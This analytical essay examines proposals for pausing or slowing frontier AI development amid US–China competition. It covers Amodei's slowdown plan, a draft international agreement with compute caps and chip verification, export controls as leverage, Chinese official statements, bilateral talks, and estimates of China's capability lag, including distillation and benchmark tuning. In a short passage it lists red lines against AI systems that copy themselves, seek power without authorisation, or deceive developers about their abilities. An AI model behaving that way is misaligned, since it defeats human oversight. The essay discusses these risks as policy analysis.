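Several critics said Beijing has no reason to cooperate with a plan to keep it behind. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Sputnik quotes from the Global Times, called it contradictory to seek China's help in pacing AI while trying to widen the lead over China. Falcucci accepts in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that the export controls may be sound, but thinks it unrealistic to call a government a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

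Sinha goes further, using a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its inputs are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. Sinha thinks Amodei expects the sprint and wants to prevent it by cutting off China's chips. He reports that in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, and that cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. He adds that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

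This criticism is right about Beijing's motives. But Amodei can answer that outside evaluators and an agreement among democracies don't require Beijing's consent, and that a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers whatever they believe about catastrophe. Chip controls could give American companies time to slow down even if China never agreed to do the same. His position is contradictory only when he asks Beijing to join.

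### Stopping together

Supporters of a mutual pause think most of this argument is irrelevant. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that China would join, and an opponent keeps replying as if America would stop alone. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter finally says. PauseAI, which Alexander describes as the biggest activist group in the area, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. The group expects China to want such a treaty too, if it is enforceable and guarantees that other nations will stop.

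Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, likewise writes that he wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt, so that no country stops alone and falls behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at recent protests for a pause, proposes that company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

Alexander's dialogue is a fair complaint about people who won't listen, but he gave the opponent only the weakest objection. Matheny's doubts about verification, unlike that objection, apply to what PauseAI wants. The pause supporter in the dialogue admits that China might refuse or cheat, and would be glad to debate it. The dialogue also fits PauseAI better than it fits the politics of September 2026, when Amodei was asking companies in democratic countries to slow down before China had agreed to anything. Trump and Johnson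 therefore had a real one-sided proposal to object to, although it was not a pause.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a full draft agreement for a mutual halt. The United States and China would be the first members of the coalition's executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse and the concentration of power, which could take decades.

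The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but could do smaller runs freely. The cap is low enough that ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^14 operations a second, would reach it in under twelve days. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so no developer could train it again under the agreement. They chose a cautious cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

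To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could rely on voluntary declarations, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies would therefore look for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the declared chips.

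The agreement also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, historically by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, below the level that would require permission. Single discoveries can reduce it faster, and the paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think monitoring is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them.

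Scher and colleagues describe a staged start in which countries first adopt measures to build confidence and transparency, then accept the full restrictions later. They point out that arms control has usually developed this way. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If an outsider or a rogue actor still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

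That threat is more believable against a small country than against China or the United States. If one of the two leading members cheated, the other's obvious remedy would be to start training again. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed Plan A, which also depends on how long the parties would have reason to comply.

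### Export controls as leverage

Supporters of a mutual pause still need China to agree, and they disagree about whether export controls make that more likely. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue thinks that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing the race. If so, anything that keeps China behind strengthens that incentive. But a government that is behind could also think that freezing everyone in place would make its second place permanent.

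In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. On this view, Washington can offer to ease pressure on China in return for its cooperation.

Export controls give Beijing a reason to sign only if Washington will lift them in return for a verified pause. If Washington will keep them in any case, Beijing bears the same harm whether it signs or not. Amodei's follow-up essay describes seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Unless he would support lifting them later, they can slow China down but can't give it a reason to sign. Scher and colleagues aim their export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, so joining would bring China a clear benefit.

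The low cap on training creates another difficulty for the bargain. A country with better models at signing could keep using them, and might keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted, because the other country could not legally train models to match them. A higher cap would let China catch up, and would probably be more acceptable to Beijing and less acceptable to Washington.

Lifting the controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans suppose. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, but Beijing has avoided buying it to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If Beijing turns down chips it could have now, a promise of more later is a weak incentive. China can also put pressure on the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington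 has to "tread carefully" because China can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones, and because American data centres depend on Chinese components.

How much China wants a pause depends largely on how its leaders see the race. Alexander thinks they mostly don't believe in superintelligence. In his account, their strategy is to stay a manageable year or two behind on models, put them to work in factories and drones sooner than the Americans do, and catch up on chips in about ten years. If he is right, they don't much fear being second at the frontier, so they would feel little pressure to sign a pause to avoid it. If they came to believe that the first superintelligence would settle everything, they would have a strong reason to want an agreement, but also to do something desperate if they couldn't get one.

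Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, worries about that second possibility. He cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Washington could then end up with a war and no agreement. This is speculation about leaders who, if Alexander is right, don't yet think in these terms. But it gives Washington a reason to pair any threat with an offer, so that Beijing has a better option than acting while it still can.

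Export controls are therefore a more reliable way to gain time than to get an agreement, provided that officials can stop chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. They can help secure an agreement only if Beijing wants the chips, believes that Washington would lift the controls, and cares enough about frontier AI to accept a pause in exchange.

### What each reply concedes

Amodei concedes most of the objection. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he assumes that Chinese developers will carry on while American companies slow down. He denies only that any slowdown would lose the lead. But under his approach, safety research gets only as much extra time as the lead allows. If alignment takes three years and the lead is one year, American companies would have to speed up again with the problem unsolved, unless China had agreed to slow down by then.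 Alexander concedes less, because he is defending rules that would slow American AI very little. But he accepts that much stricter rules could one day slow it substantially, perhaps in the 2030s when China has solved its chip shortage, and that the China objection would then be relevant.

Advocates of a mutual pause concede that a unilateral pause would be a mistake. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American technological lead, forgo useful AI, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, but they accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such an agreement.

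They also give Beijing a veto, whereas American companies could carry out most of Amodei's plan while China did nothing.

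## Beijing's view of calls to slow down

Any joint slowdown needs China's agreement. In September 2026, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the idea on two consecutive days, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave noticeably different answers.

### The Foreign Ministry's answers

On Monday 14 September, Guo was asked about the calls by Amodei, Musk and others to slow down, and about Amodei's claim that China's AI threatened American security. He replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted everyone to promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

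Guo was probably objecting to Amodei's description of China as a threat, and taking no position on how dangerous AI is. I base this on the translation in Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, which has him warning against "spreading threat narratives". The translation "fear-mongering" sounds to an English reader like a dismissal of the danger from AI, which Trump had dismissed the day before.

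Guo's remarks on Tuesday support this reading. A Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate on his view and explain how China assesses risks such as AI being used to make biological weapons. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) carries the exchange and credits it to the ministry's website. Guo said that because AI was developing so fast, it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and "prevent it from getting out of control", as translated in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to an updated AI safety framework Chinese authorities released the day before. He did not say whether China would slow down, or under what conditions.

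He was clearer about who should make the rules. He said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries and approach Beijing afterwards, so the two men disagree about the order of steps, whatever the limits turn out to be.

Guo also said that China wanted to build a "just and equitable system for global AI governance". The transcript in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) shows that Xi Jinping had already used this slogan in the title of his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi told the conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi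 Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He offered to help developing countries build their own AI.

The low cap that Scher and colleagues propose would be hard to reconcile with Xi's speech, because someone who sees unequal access as an injustice will dislike a pause that freezes the present ranking.

### The Global Times and containment

The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was blunter than the ministry. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, an editorial called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" and said it was full of provisions to contain China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper's editorials show which arguments the authorities are happy to see in print, though they are not government policy.

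The Global Times's argument depends on considering Amodei's limited slowdown together with his proposed chip controls and crackdown on distillation. If all three worked, both countries would develop AI more slowly and the United States would still be ahead. The newspaper therefore sees the slowdown as an easier way for the United States to keep its lead.

This is a fair description of what the plan would do to China, but Global Times has less evidence for its claims about motive. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told its reporters that American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a small delay but more than Ma predicted. Another of the paper's experts, the trade researcher Li Yong, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose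 huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming lead.

The same article argues that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both want to protect American dominance. The paper's experts draw this conclusion because Johnson refuses a moratorium on the grounds that China might catch up, and Amodei limits his slowdown for the same reason. This overlooks a real disagreement about whether AI might escape human control. The argument is also convenient for Beijing, because anybody who accepts it can reject the slowdown without discussing whether the danger is real.

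Yet the editorial treated that danger as serious enough to use against Amodei in arguing for China's inclusion. It warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would significantly increase "risks of loss of control", according to Mint.

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports the view of Xin Qiang, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Goldstein and Salib predicted that China would refuse any deal that kept it permanently second. Xin's remark is some evidence for this, though he did not say that China would refuse a deal that let it catch up.

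### Chinese support for shared limits

Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown on safety grounds. The people in China who have come closest to doing so are mostly university scientists. Several of them take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements. Regular participants include Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the 2023 letter, have signed statements alongside them.

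At their first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants asked governments to require the registration of models above a certain level of capability. In Beijing the following March, they agreed on red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power without authorisation, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. They also wanted each government to register training runs above a threshold of compute or capability, so that it would know who was training the most advanced systems on its territory.

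Registration would be a useful start for a pause, because a government cannot stop training runs it doesn't know about. But it would not stop anyone from training, and the red line on self-improvement allows self-improvement when a human approves. In Venice in September 2024, the group went further and called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. It also wanted national safety authorities to agree in advance on tripwires and emergency plans. None of these statements included a call for a general halt to frontier training.

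Yao and Zhang have also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which comes much closer to calling for a pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Their signatures show that prominent people in China can back a ban in public, but neither man speaks for the government, so the signatures are not evidence that the Communist Party agrees.

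Chinese officials have also talked about stopping AI, but in vaguer terms. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that humanity needed the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Being able to stop a system in an emergency is much less than agreeing not to build it. The remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging quotations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute also published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so it had a reason to look for such quotations.

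More recently the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Business Standard. Officials who say such things may be worried about losing control of AI or of information and technology. After Xi's July speech, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, saw the same ambiguity in reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. The contributor could not tell whether the motive was concern about alignment or fear that Chinese know-how was leaking abroad.

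### Talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

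Biden and Xi did agree on one limit on AI when they affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appeared in accounts of their meeting, with no inspections or penalties. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither had announced any wish to let AI launch its missiles. The commitment covered only this use of AI and did not restrict training.

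Contact resumed in September 2026 through trade officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the talks left out chip export controls. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led a "first dialogue" on AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It was the first within the two countries' trade consultations, as they had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

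By the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which uses the term "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, in the White House account, the leaders also agreed to call it "super intelligence".

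The channel was still mostly a plan two months later. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, each government has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, and it may prefer not to report embarrassing ones.

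Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the next round of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments had set that round for 27 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to deal with "keeping human judgment firmly in command", besides the exchange on testing models.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. That covers much more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports him saying that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military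 Situations* (2026) quotes its report that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". A human who approves a machine's plan without reading it would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording, so the agreement's value will depend on details that neither leader supplied.

### What Washington has offered

Beijing's statements make one part of premise 1 almost certain: Chinese developers would carry on if American developers stopped alone. Guo gave no hint that China would follow an American pause, and Chinese executives aren't asking to follow one.

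Whether Beijing would accept a mutual, verified pause remains an open question, because nobody in a position to offer one has done so. The plan that the Global Times attacked came from Amodei, a company executive, and would have kept China behind. Amodei calls a full pause undesirable. The American government has offered talks, incident warnings and human involvement in military decisions, and Beijing has accepted all three. It agreed to the channel for incident warnings within a week of Bessent's proposal.

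Trump has meanwhile ruled out anything more ambitious, saying at the Shenzhen summit, which Xi chaired, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology. His position is not entirely clear, because Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. But a binding cap on training would be hard to reconcile with either remark. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese officials who suspected that American safety proposals were a cover for containment had little reason to change their minds.

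An objector can fairly answer that Beijing has not offered a pause either. Guo had two chances to say that China would stop if the United States did, and he used neither. China could also propose a cap at the United Nations, the forum it prefers, but its speeches there have mostly been about spreading AI to poorer countries. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked American visitors for more dialogue and cooperation on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). He also objected to treating such subjects too much as matters of security, which is Beijing's usual complaint about the chip controls.

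The commitments Beijing has accepted were easy to make, and a government that welcomes a telephone line might still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. A better test would be a proposal from Washington that bound both countries equally, let Chinese developers reach the same ceiling as American ones, and eased the chip controls once inspections had begun. Beijing might well reject it, but its refusal of Amodei's terms is weak evidence that it would, because the proposal would remove most of the grounds for the two complaints Chinese spokesmen and newspapers make most often, about containment and a permanent American lead.

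## How far behind Chinese developers are

Chinese developers would almost certainly keep training if American developers paused alone, but they would take the lead only if they could close the gap before the Americans resumed. Researchers usually measure this gap by the *capability lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. If the best Chinese model today does as well on tests as the best American model did seven months ago, the lag is seven months.

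### What happened after the 2023 letter

In its FAQ of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute claimed that six months was too short for others to catch up with the largest developers. It gave no evidence, but enough time has now passed to check. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. These are its scores for GPT-4 and some of the Chinese models that followed:

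| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.8 |
| June 2023 | Baichuan-7B | Baichuan | 85.6 |
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 111.8 |
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI | 117.3 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 125.5 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.3 |

The Chinese scores begin in June 2023, so they can't show exactly what Chinese models could do on the day of the letter, but they suggest that Chinese developers were far from matching GPT-4. Baichuan's June model scored lower than the smallest of the Llama models that Meta had released in February, although Epoch AI doubts that it was the best Chinese model at the time. Qwen-14B came out at the end of September, days after the letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended, and it still scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.6), from the family behind the original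 ChatGPT. The scores have wide error ranges, but even the top of Qwen-14B's range (118.0) is below the bottom of GPT-4's (118.6).

Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. DeepSeek-V2 is the model in its table that fits, since Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal. The FAQ's claim was correct by a margin of about eight months.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who study Chinese AI, argued in Foreign Affairs in June 2023 that Americans overrated China's strength in the field. The scores for that year support their argument, but it would have been much harder to make by January 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 beat its score four months later.

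A two-year unilateral pause would have turned out very differently from a six-month one. In March 2025, American developers who had stopped at GPT-4 would have faced DeepSeek's R1, which is about as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 is above Qwen-14B. This comparison somewhat overstates the case against a pause, because DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. If nobody in America had trained anything beyond GPT-4, DeepSeek would have had to discover that for itself. But it would have had time to try, because it matched GPT-4 ten months before the two years were up.

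### The lag since then

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It measured the lag each day as the time since an American model first surpassed the best Chinese model available that day. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old.

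Epoch AI's newer figure of four months, for January to May 2026, isn't comparable with the older figure for Chinese developers, so it doesn't show that they have nearly halved the gap. It measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whatever their country, although the strongest open-weight models in its table for those months are Chinese. It also depends on a generous rule for when an open model has caught up with an older closed one. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and the open model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so this series doesn't show the lag shrinking.

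In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas, and that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. NDTV lists V4 Pro among the models used for that estimate. The British estimate is lower than CAISI's, presumably because the two institutes tested V4 Pro on different tasks.

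SPAR (2026), a research program, compared 447 models and found that the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold depending on the metric. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". His figure is towards the upper end of the other estimates.

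In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that the lag had nearly vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

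The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, taken at face value, this would mean a single release had cut the lag from half a year to a few weeks. OpenAI had launched its newest model seven days before K3, and Anthropic had launched its own 37 days before.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports, however, that a joint American and British assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. That result is uncertain, because CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws. K3 probably matched the American models in some kinds of coding and in the answers that users prefer, but not in everything. For someone worried about a hostile power with dangerous AI, the cyber result matters more than K3's ability to build websites.

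### Why a 3% gap can be a long one

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. According to Heffernan, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. These percentages can give the impression that Chinese developers are only a week or two behind.

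Measuring the gap as a percentage of the score is misleading, because the best models' scores rise only a few percent in half a year, so a developer six months behind will trail by only a few percent. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, about 5% below the 159.4 of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. But the best American score had been about 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and had passed 153 by November, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. American developers had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score between five and eight months before its release.

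The percentage also depends on the scale's starting point, which is arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the models' ranking and the lag in months would stay the same, but the 5% gap would become 3%.

Stanford's 2.7% has the same defect. It compares two Arena ratings, 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Ratings of this type come from chess, and only the difference between them means anything:

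chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

For a difference of 39 points, the formula predicts that voters would choose the American answer over the Chinese one 56% of the time. This slight preference is weak evidence of how the two models would compare on a task too hard for most voters to judge.

The percentage gap can be large again on a different test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports late-November scores on one index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. Chinese developers can hardly have fallen from 3% to 28% behind in seven weeks. Ahmed warns that the lag may grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

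Benchmarks can also make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. Many benchmarks have public questions, so a developer can train a model on similar problems and keep whichever version scores best. The score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. A trailing developer has a particular reason to do this, because matching the leader's published scores is the easiest way to show that it has caught up. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen. It thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more for public benchmarks.

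But American developers exaggerate their models' performance too. SPAR compared 194 scores that developers had reported for their own models with independent tests of the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

Comparing release dates also understates the lag. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models for internal use for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but the direction is probably right, since most of the known errors make Chinese developers look closer than they are.

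### Chips and money

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less hardware. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the ratio would rise if Washington's new limits on rentals work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

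The spending gap is smaller among the largest companies. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five big American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. That is seven or eight times the $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, though Chinese spending was growing slightly faster. Revenue is a bigger problem for the Chinese companies because most of them give their best models away. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. They don't lack skilled people, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China.

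China could close the hardware gap by making its own chips. On paper, these are approaching Western chips in computing power, but Epoch AI describes the software needed to run them as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Export controls make training more expensive for these developers but not impossible, because they can use Chinese chips when they have to.

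Chinese developers also get American chips in ways the controls were meant to prevent. Nobody publishes reliable figures for smuggling, but in projections by the Institute for Progress that Scott Alexander cited, smuggling at its usual rate cuts the American advantage in new compute from 31 times to ten. Smuggled chips would then supply about two-thirds of the compute China adds in a year. Moonshot's critics accuse it of having trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand, which would not require smuggling chips into China. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded", Heffernan reports.

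From the way capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage should by itself be worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each one buys a little over three months:

lead from compute alone, in months ≈ 3.25 × number of doublings in the compute advantage

American developers could give up half their compute and lose only about three of the 13 months. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that slowing down by limiting compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. That conclusion doesn't cover a full halt. However, the measured lead is only about half as long as the difference in compute would predict.

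### Learning from the leader

The Institute for Progress attributes most of the missing half to distillation, which is much cheaper than learning by trial and error to produce answers of the same quality. It estimates that distillation shortens Chinese developers' lag by about six and a half months. The evidence for this estimate is thin and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with R1.

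There is better evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese developers, about 13 million of them from MiniMax, as ChinaTalk reports. Anthropic also counted 151 million exchanges in a September campaign by Alibaba, which was aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Both counts come from the company being copied, which has a stake in the matter. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls.

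Chinese developers learn from American ones in other ways too, and the general name for this learning is *diffusion*. They can read published research, hire people who have heard what works, or steal secrets. They can also wait for the price of training material to fall. The best American laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Months later, the vendors often sell the same material to others for much less. ChinaTalk estimates that without diffusion, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

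Some people credit Chinese engineering. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training compute. Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, so the 14 months between the two models would explain a saving of only about three and a half times. DeepSeek's own ingenuity may well account for some of the remaining factor of about six. ChinaTalk is sceptical that ingenuity explains the general pattern, because American labs can run more experiments and can copy whatever Chinese labs publish.

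American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning of their models. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its defences have cut what distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some of them sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skill, because customers can see every action the model takes on their own machines and test whether the code works. Chinese developers seem to have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the Americans. The short lag in coding is a concern because AI research consists largely of software work.

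Still, if about half of Chinese developers' ability to keep up comes from following American ones, their speed depends partly on how fast the Americans move. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept building but held each new model back for an extra six months, the true gap would probably hold or even widen, because Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from in the meantime.

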